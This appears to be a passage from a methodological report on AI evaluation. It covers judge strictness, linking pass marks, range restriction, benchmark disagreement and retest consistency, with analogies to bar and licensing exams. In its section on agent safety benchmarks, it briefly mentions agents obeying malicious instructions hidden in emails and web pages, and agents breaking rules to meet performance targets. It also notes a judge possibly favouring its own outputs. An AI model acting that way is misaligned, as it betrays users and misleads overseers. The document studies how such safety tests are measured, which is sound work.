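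When two judges differ in strictness, a third can show which one is the outlier. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges scored 1,602 attempts by nine models at scientific tasks. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.955. But the judges' average scores were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38, so the first judge was clearly stricter than the other two. *K-Bench* points out that this doesn't make the other two right. Judges can share a mistake, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds no clear relationship between how much judges agree and how accurate they are.

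Judges can differ extremely in strictness. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. Recall, the share of truly harmful responses that a judge catches, was 0.97 for a purpose-built classifier and 0.06, 0.17 and 0.65 for three small general-purpose models. The published accuracy figures imply that people labelled about 45% of the responses harmful, while the classifier would report an attack success rate of about 53% and the small models about 3%, 8% and 36%. Gao did not tune the prompts for the small models, so better wording might have helped, and the results are a poor guide to today's best judges. But they do show that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

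### Strictness and scatter in law exams

German law exams have a fixed pass mark, which makes them a useful test case. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI systems write solutions to 15 exam-style cases. GPT-5.4-mini graded them out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. To check its grades, human experts graded 45 solutions, with three experts grading each. On the 30 solutions written by people, some with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, and kappa for agreement on pass or fail was 0.60. On the 15 written by AI systems, the correlation was 0.64 and kappa was 0.40.

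Strictness does not explain these low figures. On the AI-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from the human graders' by only −0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation was 16.2. The limits of agreement are therefore −32 to 31 points, on a scale where 50 is a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another judge in the study, was 18.2 points too generous on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4 and limits of 2 to 35. Gemini would be the worse judge with a pass mark of 50, but most of its error is a shift that a higher pass mark could correct. GPT-5.4-mini's errors would remain because they go in both directions. These estimates are rough because they come from only 15 solutions. The human average is also an imperfect reference, since the highest and lowest of the three human grades for a solution were typically 24 points apart.

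Six judges graded the 12 systems' solutions. *BenGER* applies its pass mark to single solutions, but readers can also use the published averages to apply one to whole systems, as they would in a release decision. The last three columns show how many systems have an average that reaches each mark.

| Judge | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini | Solutions passed | Systems at 50 or above | Systems at 60 or above | Systems at 70 or above |
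|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | | 62% | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 58% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 71% | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.94 | 59% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 74% | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 88% | 12 | 8 | 6 |

With a pass mark of 50, GPT-5.4-mini passes seven systems and Qwen passes all twelve. Two judges must also disagree on at least as large a share of individual solutions as the difference between their pass rates. If one judge passes 62% of solutions and another passes 88%, they must give different verdicts on at least 26%, whatever the correlation between their scores.

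Qwen's scores show the shift described at the start of this section, and Gemini's show the stretch. Qwen's system averages are about 13 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's, and the gap is always between 7 and 19 points. The two judges' averages have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, but Lin's concordance coefficient is only 0.55, which clearly shows the disagreement. Gemini adds 13 to 19 points for the five systems that GPT-5.4-mini ranks highest and almost nothing for the three it ranks lowest. Subtracting a constant from Gemini's scores would therefore make them too low for weak systems or leave them too high for strong ones.

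### When an average replaces a pass rate

Changing the scoring rule can also change the order of the models, and then the results differ in more than strictness. *EverydayBench*, the test of everyday digital work described in the first section, produces both an average score and a pass rate for each agent. Huang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two measures across 19 combinations of model and agent software. One combination, the Qwen Code software running GPT-6 Sol, ranked 17th by average score but 8th by pass rate.

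Such reversals are possible because the average includes partial success and the pass rate doesn't. An agent that scores 84 on every task has an average of 84 but passes none of them if the cutoff is 85. An agent that scores 100 on half the tasks and 50 on the rest has a lower average, 75, but passes half of them. Any cutoff on the average score that passes the second agent would also pass the first.

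Moving the cutoff for a single task, by contrast, mostly changes strictness, as the first section showed. Suppose a company will use an agent only if it passes at least half of its tasks. Of the 19 combinations, 11 qualify with a cutoff of 75%, seven with 80%, two with 85% and none with 90%.

### Giving each method its own pass mark

Educational testing has a standard remedy for differences in strictness, called linking. When a new edition of an exam is harder than the last, the testing organisation finds the score on the new edition that corresponds to the old pass mark and makes that the new pass mark. AI evaluators can do the same by running both methods on the same set of models and converting one method's pass mark to the equivalent score on the other.

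There are several ways to convert it. The simplest is to subtract the average difference, which gave 88 in the twelve-model example. Linear linking also matches the standard deviations, like the conversion tables in the previous section:

pass mark for B = 86 + (8.97 / 8.68) × (90 − 88) = 88.07

Here 8.97 and 8.68 are the standard deviations of the B and A scores. The extra 0.07 is just enough to fail models 6 and 7, which both scored 88. The two methods still disagree about one model, but it is now model 7 instead of model 6. A third approach, equipercentile linking, chooses the mark that passes the same share of models under both methods. Here that share is half, or six models, but B can pass only five or seven because models 6 and 7 are tied. Letting a release depend on which of these formulas someone picked is unwise, so a model this close to the mark needs more evidence.

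Linking works well for some of the judges in *BenGER*. If each judge has its own pass mark, set so that seven systems pass, Qwen's pass mark rises to just over 65 and it passes the same seven systems as GPT-5.4-mini. The five disagreements between them were therefore all due to strictness. The two Claude judges also pass the same seven. Gemini and DeepSeek pass DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-5.4-mini, though the high score GPT-5.4-mini gave itself may partly reflect favouritism. If only four systems may pass, four of the five other judges each replace one of GPT-5.4-mini's choices with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

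Matching the pass rates doesn't make the same models pass. The disagreement that the previous section calculated from the correlation remains after linking. If each judge's pass mark in the 79-model study were set at that judge's median score, the 29-point gap in average attack success would no longer matter. But if the scores are roughly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.87 implies that the judges would still disagree on about 13 of the 79 models (16%).

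The Bengali study provides a more extreme case when judges are compared on single responses. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 15.4% of responses as unsafe, and its kappa with the Claude judge was 0.014. Islam and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of thresholds, because Claude rated almost the same share, 15.8%, as fully harmful. But a difference in strictness can explain only part of the disagreement. Claude rated 53.6% of responses unsafe overall. If Llama Guard had flagged only responses from that group, kappa would have been about 0.27. A kappa of 0.014 implies that Claude considered about 44% of the flagged responses safe, barely fewer than the 46% expected if Llama Guard had flagged responses at random.

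A link may also fail for models unlike those used to estimate it. Gemini graded the human-written law solutions 6.8 points too high and the AI-written ones 18.2 points too high, so a correction based on the first group would be far too small for the second. When Nagl and colleagues subtracted each judge's measured offset, the pass rates still differed, though their range narrowed from 58–88% to 46–62%.

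Linking also carries over any mistakes in the old standard, so if method A's pass mark was too lenient, the linked mark for B will be too. A developer who uses equipercentile linking should estimate the link once, on models scored by both methods, and then keep it fixed. If the developer reset the mark for each new batch so that the same share always passed, whether a model passed would depend on its rank within the batch.

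## Why agreement across all models overstates agreement near the pass mark

Both the correlation between two methods and the share of matching verdicts depend on which models are compared. In the twelve-model example, a developer with a pass mark of 90 doesn't need a second method to see that model 1 fails, since it scores 70 under method A and 67 under method B. The doubtful cases are the five models that score from 88 to 93 under A, and the two methods agree much less about these five than about all twelve.

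| | All twelve models | Five models near the pass mark | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.992 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Same verdict | 10 of 12 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 7 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between A and B | 1.13 points | 1.34 points | 0.95 points |

The gap between a model's two scores varies by about a point in every column. That variation matters little among models whose scores run from 70 to 99, but it can easily reorder models that all score around 90. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

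To see how large it should be, suppose each score is the sum of a part that both methods share and some scatter specific to the method, and that the scatter is as large for weak models as for strong ones. If both methods' scores have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), the shared part makes up a fraction r of it and the scatter makes up 1 − r. Dropping the weakest and strongest models shrinks the shared part but not the scatter, so

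r among the remaining models = 1 − (1 − r) × (variance among all models / variance among the remaining models)

*Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses this formula in reverse to estimate how well two supervisors' ratings would agree across a less selected group, since employers often rate only the staff they have kept.

In the twelve-model example, the variance of the A scores is 69 for all the models and 3.44 for the five near the pass mark, so the formula gives

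1 − 0.0076 × (69 / 3.44) = 0.85

The documentation for the Personality Project's *rangeCorrection* software includes a related formula for samples chosen by their scores on one of the two methods, as these five models were. The formula gives 0.87, while the actual figure is 0.80, but with so few models the difference could easily be chance.

Adding very weak and very strong models raises the correlation between two evaluations without making either more precise. Bland and Altman found the same effect when they compared two breathing meters. The correlation was 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 for people above. They called it "absurd" to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than across everyone.

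Adding models that fail under both methods also inflates agreement on pass/fail verdicts. If the developer adds twelve old models that score below 60 under both methods, raw agreement rises from 83% to 92% and kappa from 0.67 to 0.75, but the methods still disagree about models 7 and 9. The share of A's passes that B reverses stays at two in six, because none of the added models pass under either method.

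### Benchmarks agree least about similar models

Perlitz and colleagues measured the effect across more than 40 benchmarks, using Kendall's tau. They compared sets of models drawn at random from the full range with sets of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. Benchmarks agreed less about neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets became smaller. Agreement also varied along the ranking, with tau just under 0.5 for the bottom models, about 0.3 for the top ones and below 0.2 for those in the middle. A tau below 0.2 means that two benchmarks put more than 40% of pairs in opposite orders. The bottom models' scores were the most spread out, which probably partly explains why benchmarks agreed more about them.

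The agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, also varied with the models included, from about 0.65 to 0.99. A third benchmark, Alpaca v2, had an agreement of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three seem to measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues advised benchmark creators to use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and to also report agreement for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They released BenchBench, software that does these calculations.

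Their data end in January 2024, so the individual figures are out of date, but newer studies find the same pattern. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI can predict what happens when a company changes how it operates. It ranked 12 models on the benchmark and again on real changes, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The same five models were at the top of both rankings, and the same three were at the bottom. But the model ranked second on the benchmark was fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth there had almost the same score.

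Safety benchmarks also agree more about models at the extremes than about those in the middle. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks of harmful behaviour and paired each one's prompts with each one's scoring procedure. They excluded one scoring procedure that labelled nearly every response unsafe, then ranked 13 open models from least to most safe under the remaining 20 combinations. The safest model always ranked in the last three, and two models with their safety training removed always ranked in the first four. Seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved around much more, including one fine-tuned for finance whose ranks spanned nine positions.

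One remedy is to combine several benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) used the scores of 57 model configurations on nine benchmarks to predict which of two closely ranked recent models would do better on a benchmark left out of the calculation. Predictions based on eight benchmarks were better than those based on four. Combining benchmarks therefore helps rank close competitors, but a pooled score still needs its own pass mark.

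### General capability makes unlike tests correlate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The page's analysis notes count 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

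It may seem odd that a maths test predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as another maths test does. A single factor, general capability, can produce this result. Suppose it accounts for 73% of the variance on every benchmark, and the remaining 27% is specific to each one. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.73, whatever subjects they cover. Now suppose someone compares only models whose general capability varies half as much. Its variance falls to a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.18, but the specific part stays at 0.27, so the correlation becomes

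0.18 / (0.18 + 0.27) = 0.40

With a pass mark at the median of this narrower group, the two benchmarks would give different pass/fail results for 37% of the models, compared with 24% at a correlation of 0.73.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models matters. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough estimates.

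*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) also links correlation to the range of scores. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, correlate at 0.72 across 34 models. The paper could not detect this relationship among leading models from before 2025 and suggests that their coding scores were too close together. The small sample may also be part of the explanation, since there were only five of these older models and their coding scores covered 32 points, not much less than the newer models' 39.

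Benchmarks can also disagree seriously about individual models even when one factor explains most of the variation in scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, one factor explained 95% of the variation in accuracy across a set of cybersecurity tasks. Two of the benchmarks both tested models on scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities and on identifying attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models had a tau of only 0.29 for severity scoring and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting answers and for handling attackers with several names, which may explain part of the disagreement.

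Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suggest that rankings also contradict each other because some models have seen more material resembling a particular test during training. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning (a short period of extra training) for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. A single factor explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%.

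This result has limited relevance to release decisions for two reasons. First, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and this 200-fold range accounts for some of the agreement. Second, users get the model as released, however uneven its preparation. If a model gives unsafe medical advice because it saw few medical examples in training, it doesn't help users that fine-tuning would fix this. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. Their method seems more relevant to testing open models for dangerous capabilities, since anyone can fine-tune those models after release.

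### Some safety tests don't correlate at all

The general factor is much weaker in safety testing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters where sizes were known, on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another. But correlations among benchmarks described as measuring refusal, or among those described as measuring bias, were often near or below zero, despite the wide range of models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that agreement depended on the kind of harm. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks' model rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

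*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails. It measured agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is based on the sum of each model's ranks. If four benchmarks ranked eleven models identically, the safest model's ranks would add up to 4 and the least safe model's to 44. If the rankings were unrelated, most totals would be close to 24. W is the variance of these totals divided by the largest variance possible. It was only 0.10 for the four benchmarks, compared with 0.955 for the three judges in *K-Bench*. Random rankings would give a W of 0.10 or higher 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

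Random rankings don't give a W of zero. On average they give one divided by the number of rankings, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. A W of 0.10 is therefore no sign of even slight agreement. (The published scores give about 0.19 if tied models share ranks, which leads to the same conclusion.)

But a sample this small can't rule out weak agreement either. One model did not complete all four benchmarks, and with the remaining eleven, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.28 between the benchmarks, so the test would usually miss anything weaker. The InjecAgent benchmark also barely distinguished the models. Ten of the eleven had an attack success rate of zero, and one attack out of 50 succeeded against the other.

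*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) has the same difficulty. Eight bias-detection tools ranked nine models with a W of 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected by chance. According to the paper, its test could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. A single correlation is just as uncertain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calculates that a correlation of −0.13 over 13 models has a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

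*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample of models can mislead. Across seven models, refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

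The benchmarks in Li's study also test different risks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. There is no strong reason to expect a model that is safe on one benchmark to be safe on the others. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven models on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo, and both results may be correct.

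However, AgentDojo and InjecAgent disagree even though they test the same risk. Essentially every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none of InjecAgent's did. If a developer required an attack success rate below 50%, all three models would fail AgentDojo and pass InjecAgent.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which found that five safety suites ranked 26 small models inconsistently, argues that conflicting results about the same or similar aspects of safety are useless for decisions. Wang and colleagues take the milder view that benchmarks of different behaviours should be expected to disagree, and that this doesn't make any of them invalid. The two positions are compatible. A low correlation is a reason to run both tests if they cover different risks, but if they are meant to cover the same risk, it is a reason to find out what each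 one measures before using either. Wang's group found a correlation of 0.72 over 19 models between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance, even after adjusting for general knowledge.

### The case for a wide range of models

People who validate tests might object that a narrow sample discards the evidence that a test works. Universities have this problem because they see grades only for the applicants they admit. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that admission tests usually correlate very weakly with later grades among admitted students, and that many studies wrongly conclude that the tests are of little use. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this inference a "time-honoured fallacy". An entrance exam may be useful because it keeps out people who would have failed, even if it can't predict which admitted students will do best.

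This is a good argument for using a wide range of models to find out what a benchmark measures. A coding benchmark that separates models that can program from models that can't measures something real, even if it can't rank the best three, but testing it only on models of similar ability could make it look worthless.

When models vary widely in general capability, even tests of different things correlate, which makes validation harder. A correlation of 0.75 between a new reasoning benchmark and an old one does not show that the new one measures reasoning if it correlates just as well with tests of factual knowledge. Desai and colleagues therefore compared correlations between benchmarks of the same concept with correlations between benchmarks of different concepts. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other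 bias benchmarks.

*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* identifies the choice of group as the main problem in correcting correlations for range. In hiring, the correlation should describe everyone who applied. For a release decision, it should describe the models that a developer might realistically submit for release, which do not include GPT-2.

Testing models near the pass mark directly is safer than estimating the near-mark correlation from a wide sample with the formulas above. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* points out that such corrections assume a straight-line relationship and equal scatter across the range. Percentage scores often violate the second assumption, since a model that is safe 99% of the time has less room to vary than one that is safe 70% of the time.

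### Which models to compare before a release decision

A model is near the pass mark if a typical difference between the two methods' scores could change whether it passes. In the twelve-model example, this group consists of models with A scores from 90 to 94, based on the limits of agreement. Suitable models for checking agreement near the mark include recent releases, earlier versions of the candidate and versions with different safety training. Choosing them by the average of their two scores is better than using method A alone, because a range based on A would exclude a model that scores 96 under A and 89 under B, even though the methods disagree about whether it passes.

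The main difficulty in measuring agreement near the pass mark is finding enough models there. If two evaluations disagree about two of five such models, that result is consistent with a true disagreement rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. If the true rate is around 40%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 independent models, and few developers have that many.

When a developer has only a few models to compare, the gaps in points between the two methods' scores are more informative than the pass/fail verdicts. Twenty models are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the gap with a standard error of about 16%, and the developer can use that estimate to calculate how often the methods would disagree at any given score. With an average gap of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 1.13, a model that scores 93 under A has an expected score of 91 under B, and would fail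 under B about one time in five. Some of the variation in the gap is measurement noise, which would appear even if the developer ran the same method twice.

Models far from the pass mark are still useful for checking whether a new method clears a model known to be unsafe, which the developer should find out before using the method. But these results belong in a separate row of the table, because combining them with results from models near the mark would make the two methods appear to agree better than they do on the models whose release is in question.

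## Classification consistency: would a second test give the same verdict?

A developer who runs the same evaluation twice on the same model may see it pass once and fail once. The model's answers vary from run to run, and if the questions are new, they may suit it better or worse. Classification consistency is the probability that two replications give the same verdict. It also provides a baseline for the disagreements between methods in the previous sections, because running one method twice would also produce some disagreement.

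### One model, two tests

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions and a model passes if it answers at least 900 of them safely. The model's true rate, meaning its long-run share of safe answers to questions of this kind, is 91%. If the questions are independent, the number of safe answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. The average is 910 and the standard deviation is

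√(1,000 × 0.91 × 0.09) = 9.0

The pass mark is therefore just over one standard deviation below the average, and the model passes about 88% of the time. A model with a true rate of 89% should fail, but it passes about 17% of the time.

Let p be a model's chance of passing. Two independent replications both pass it with probability p² and both fail it with probability (1 − p)², so

chance of the same verdict twice = p² + (1 − p)²

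| True rate | Chance of passing | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 95% |
| 89% | 17% | 72% |
| 90% | 53% | 50% |
| 91% | 88% | 78% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

Consistency is lowest for a model exactly at the pass mark, where the second verdict matches the first only about half the time, however long the test is. (The chance of passing there is slightly over half because a score of exactly 900 counts as a pass.) A longer test raises consistency for every other model. For the model with a true rate of 91%, consistency is 63% with 250 questions, 78% with 1,000 and 97% with 4,000.

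### From one model to a group

An exam board usually wants one figure for the whole exam, so in 1976 the educational researcher Michael Subkoviak proposed averaging p² + (1 − p)² over all candidates, where p is a candidate's chance of passing. In the twelve-model example, suppose method A has 1,000 questions and its scores are the models' true rates. Models 5, 6, 7 and 8 then have consistencies of 95%, 72%, 78% and 98%, and the other eight practically always get the same verdict. The average over all twelve is 0.95, and kappa is 0.90. A rerun of method A would reverse 0.57 verdicts on average, and models 6 and 7 account for 87% of that.

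Subkoviak's index has a known bias when the calculation uses observed scores in place of true ones. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, extends the index to tests with partly correct answers and explains the problem. Measurement noise spreads the observed scores out more widely than the true scores, so candidates seem to be further from the pass mark than they are, and the verdicts seem more consistent than they are. The correction pulls each score towards the average:

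adjusted score = average + √reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and it equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests. Multiplying scores by the square root of the reliability gives adjusted scores with the same variance as the true scores.

The correction matters mostly for short tests. Wan, Brennan and Lee (2007), in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments*, simulated a test with 25 multiple-choice and two essay questions and a pass mark near the average score. The real consistency was about 0.70, while the estimate was 0.77 without the correction and about 0.70 with it. For method A, whose reliability with 1,000 questions would be 0.986, the correction changes no score by more than 0.13 points.

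Lee recommends the correction for group averages but not for individual candidates, because it biases each candidate's score towards the average of the others. A developer deciding on one model should therefore start from that model's own score.

### Estimating consistency from a single test

Candidates remember exam questions, so a board can't give them the same exam twice under the same conditions. Statisticians have developed several ways to estimate consistency from one sitting.

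The simplest, by Peng and Subkoviak in 1980, assumes that the scores on two equivalent tests would follow a bivariate normal distribution. This is the calculation from the second section, with the test's reliability in place of the correlation between two methods. A test with a reliability of 0.90 and a pass mark at the median would reverse 14.4% of verdicts, so its consistency is about 86%. For any pass mark, the formula is

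consistency = 1 − 2 × (share passing one test − share passing both)

*A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024) works through an invented ten-question exam with a reliability of 0.60. Under a normal distribution, 68.1% of candidates would pass the first test and 55.0% would pass both. The difference, 13.1%, is the share who would pass the first test and fail the second. An equal share would do the opposite, so the consistency is 1 − 2 × 0.131 = 0.74.

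Real scores are often lopsided, and many exams mix multiple-choice questions with essays. Samuel Livingston and Charles Lewis developed a more flexible method, which has become one of the most widely used. It replaces the real exam with an imaginary one that consists of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions and is just as precise:

1. Calculate how many questions the imaginary exam needs. This is the effective test length.
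2. Estimate how the true scores are distributed by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve between a lower and an upper limit, to the observed scores.
3. For each true score, use the binomial distribution to find the chance of passing an exam of that length.
4. Calculate p² + (1 − p)² at each true score and average over the fitted curve.

The method then adjusts the results so that the predicted pass rate matches the real one. The formula for the first step is

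effective length = [(average − lowest score) × (highest score − average) − reliability × variance] / [variance × (1 − reliability)]

The numerator is the variance that a single right-or-wrong question would have on this scale, averaged over the candidates. The denominator is the noise variance of the real exam's scores. Because the noise variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of questions, dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the number of questions. If an exam's noise variance is four times the amount expected from its number of questions, its effective length is a quarter of its real length.

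The effective length depends heavily on what counts as the lowest and highest score. One bar exam that Wan and colleagues studied had an average of 197.3, a standard deviation of 26.3 and a reliability of 0.866. With the lowest and highest scores that candidates actually got (113 and 264), which the study seems to have used, the effective length is 54. With the lowest and highest possible marks (10 and 320), it is about 240. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, report that the consistency estimate is not sensitive to this choice. In their evaluation, the estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

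Item-response methods drop the assumption that all questions are equally difficult. They estimate the chance that a candidate of a given ability gets each question right, work out how the total score would vary at that ability, and then average over abilities as before. *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories* (Lee, Hanson and Brennan, 2000) compared an item-response model with two binomial models on real test data. The item-response model fitted the data better and gave somewhat higher estimates of consistency.

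This is probably partly because a fixed mix of easy and hard questions produces a steadier total than equally hard questions do. In the extreme case, a model answers the same 910 questions safely every time and the other 90 unsafely. Its score on those 1,000 questions never changes, although the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 9 safe answers.

### How consistent licensing exams are

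Wolkowitz and Smith compared the normal method, the Livingston-Lewis method and a simpler method that Wolkowitz had proposed, using two simulated and three real exams. On a simulated exam with normally distributed scores and a reliability of 0.898, all three gave nearly the same estimates of consistency. With the pass mark at the most common score, where consistency was lowest, the estimates were 0.857, 0.857 and 0.844.

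The methods' estimates differed more when scores were lopsided. On a real licensing exam with a pass mark of 63 out of 80, the normal method estimated consistency at 0.84, Livingston-Lewis at 0.78 and Wolkowitz's method at 0.80. On a simulated exam where 307 of the 1,000 candidates scored exactly 30 out of 31, the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 with a pass mark of 30. Scores on saturated AI benchmarks are lopsided in the same way, so the normal method is a poor choice for them. Wolkowitz and Smith could not determine which estimate was closest to the truth. In the simulations by Wan and colleagues, where the truth was known, the errors of the normal and Livingston-Lewis methods were mostly below 0.02.

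Wan's group also analysed real bar exams from two American jurisdictions. Each exam had 200 multiple-choice questions and nine or ten essays, and the group set a hypothetical pass mark at 65% of the maximum score. The estimated consistency was 0.85 to 0.87 in one jurisdiction and 0.83 to 0.86 in the other, depending on the method, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.71. About one candidate in six or seven would therefore get a different verdict on a second exam, even though the reliabilities were respectable (0.87 and 0.85).

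The estimates rose to about 0.90 when the researchers compared each candidate's actual verdict with one simulated retest, instead of comparing two simulated tests. This calculation treats the score behind the actual verdict as the candidate's true score, so only the retest can give a wrong verdict. AI developers can easily make the same choice without noticing. If a model scores 91% on 1,000 questions and the developer repeatedly resamples those questions, the model will pass about 88% of the resampled tests, but two fresh tests of a model with a true score of 91% would give the same verdict only 78% of the time.

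Consistency varies widely among other licensing exams. Puhan and Gall estimated values from 0.760 to 0.999 for 29 teacher-certification tests. Consistency was higher for tests whose average score was far from the pass mark, and higher for multiple-choice tests than for those with written answers. A value of 0.999 may therefore mean only that hardly anyone scored near the pass mark.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition) contains the profession's guidelines, published jointly by three American associations, for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and measurement in education (NCME). Under Standard 2.16, anyone who uses a test to classify people should estimate the percentage who "would be classified in the same way on two replications of the procedure". The standard's comment recommends a direct retest if test security allows it, the candidates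 have not changed and the sample is large enough. Under other standards, test makers should define what counts as a replication and report the standard error near the pass mark.

The guidelines set no minimum for consistency. In 1988 Subkoviak suggested it should exceed 0.85 for serious decisions. Wolkowitz and Smith accept this as a goal but consider it unrealistic for some licensing exams. Exam writers often aim questions at the level of a barely qualified candidate, which can cluster scores around the pass mark.

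They also argue against using kappa for this purpose. In their example, 90 of 100 candidates pass twice, five fail twice and five get mixed verdicts. Raw agreement is 95%, but kappa is only 0.64, which they consider misleadingly low. But for a safety test, the low kappa looks like a useful warning, because three of the eight candidates who failed the first time passed the second time.

### Testing an AI model again

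An AI model normally starts each run without any memory of the last one, so a developer can repeat the evaluation and count the verdicts. If v out of k runs pass, the share of pairs of runs with matching verdicts is

[v(v − 1) + (k − v)(k − v − 1)] / [k(k − 1)]

With eight passes in ten runs, the estimate is (56 + 2) / 90 = 0.64. It needs no assumption about how scores are distributed, but it is very rough. Eight passes out of ten are compatible with a chance of passing from 44% to 97%, and therefore with a consistency from 50% to 95%. The ten scores contain more information than the ten verdicts. A developer can use a bell curve with the scores' average and standard deviation to estimate how often a run would fall below the pass mark.

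A developer who has several runs has little reason to base the verdict on just one. Pooling five runs with 1,000 new questions each gives a test of 5,000 questions, which raises the consistency for a model with a true rate of 91% from 78% to 99%. Taking the best of the five runs instead would be much more lenient. Single-test estimates are still useful when each run is expensive, when people have to grade the answers, or when a reader has only one run's published results.

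*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each combination of model and reasoning strategy 30 times on six benchmarks. Scores for different combinations overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse their ranking. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero doesn't reliably prevent variation between runs. *MARO* (2026), a study of AI question answering on Korean policy reports, cites earlier findings that outputs vary even under settings meant to be deterministic. An AI judge can also change its verdict on the same response at temperature zero.

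Licensing exams usually report consistency as a group average, which works poorly for AI models. A bar examiner can expect next year's candidates to resemble this year's, so the average is some guide to a future candidate's chance of a reversal. AI models are few, many are versions of one another, and developers keep improving them, often with the same benchmarks in mind. The average also rises when a developer adds old models that always fail, as does the agreement between two methods. Adding twelve such models raises the average from 0.95 to 0.98, but model 6 still has only a 72% chance of getting the same verdict twice. An average could help a regulator choose between two evaluations before any model has taken them, provided that the sample resembles the models likely to be considered for release. For a particular release, the developer should report that model's own chance of passing.

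### What changes between replications

The chance of passing, and therefore the consistency, depends on which parts of the evaluation the developer redraws. In the earlier example of a model that always answers the same 910 questions safely, rerunning the same questions gives a consistency of 100%, while drawing 1,000 new questions gives 78%.

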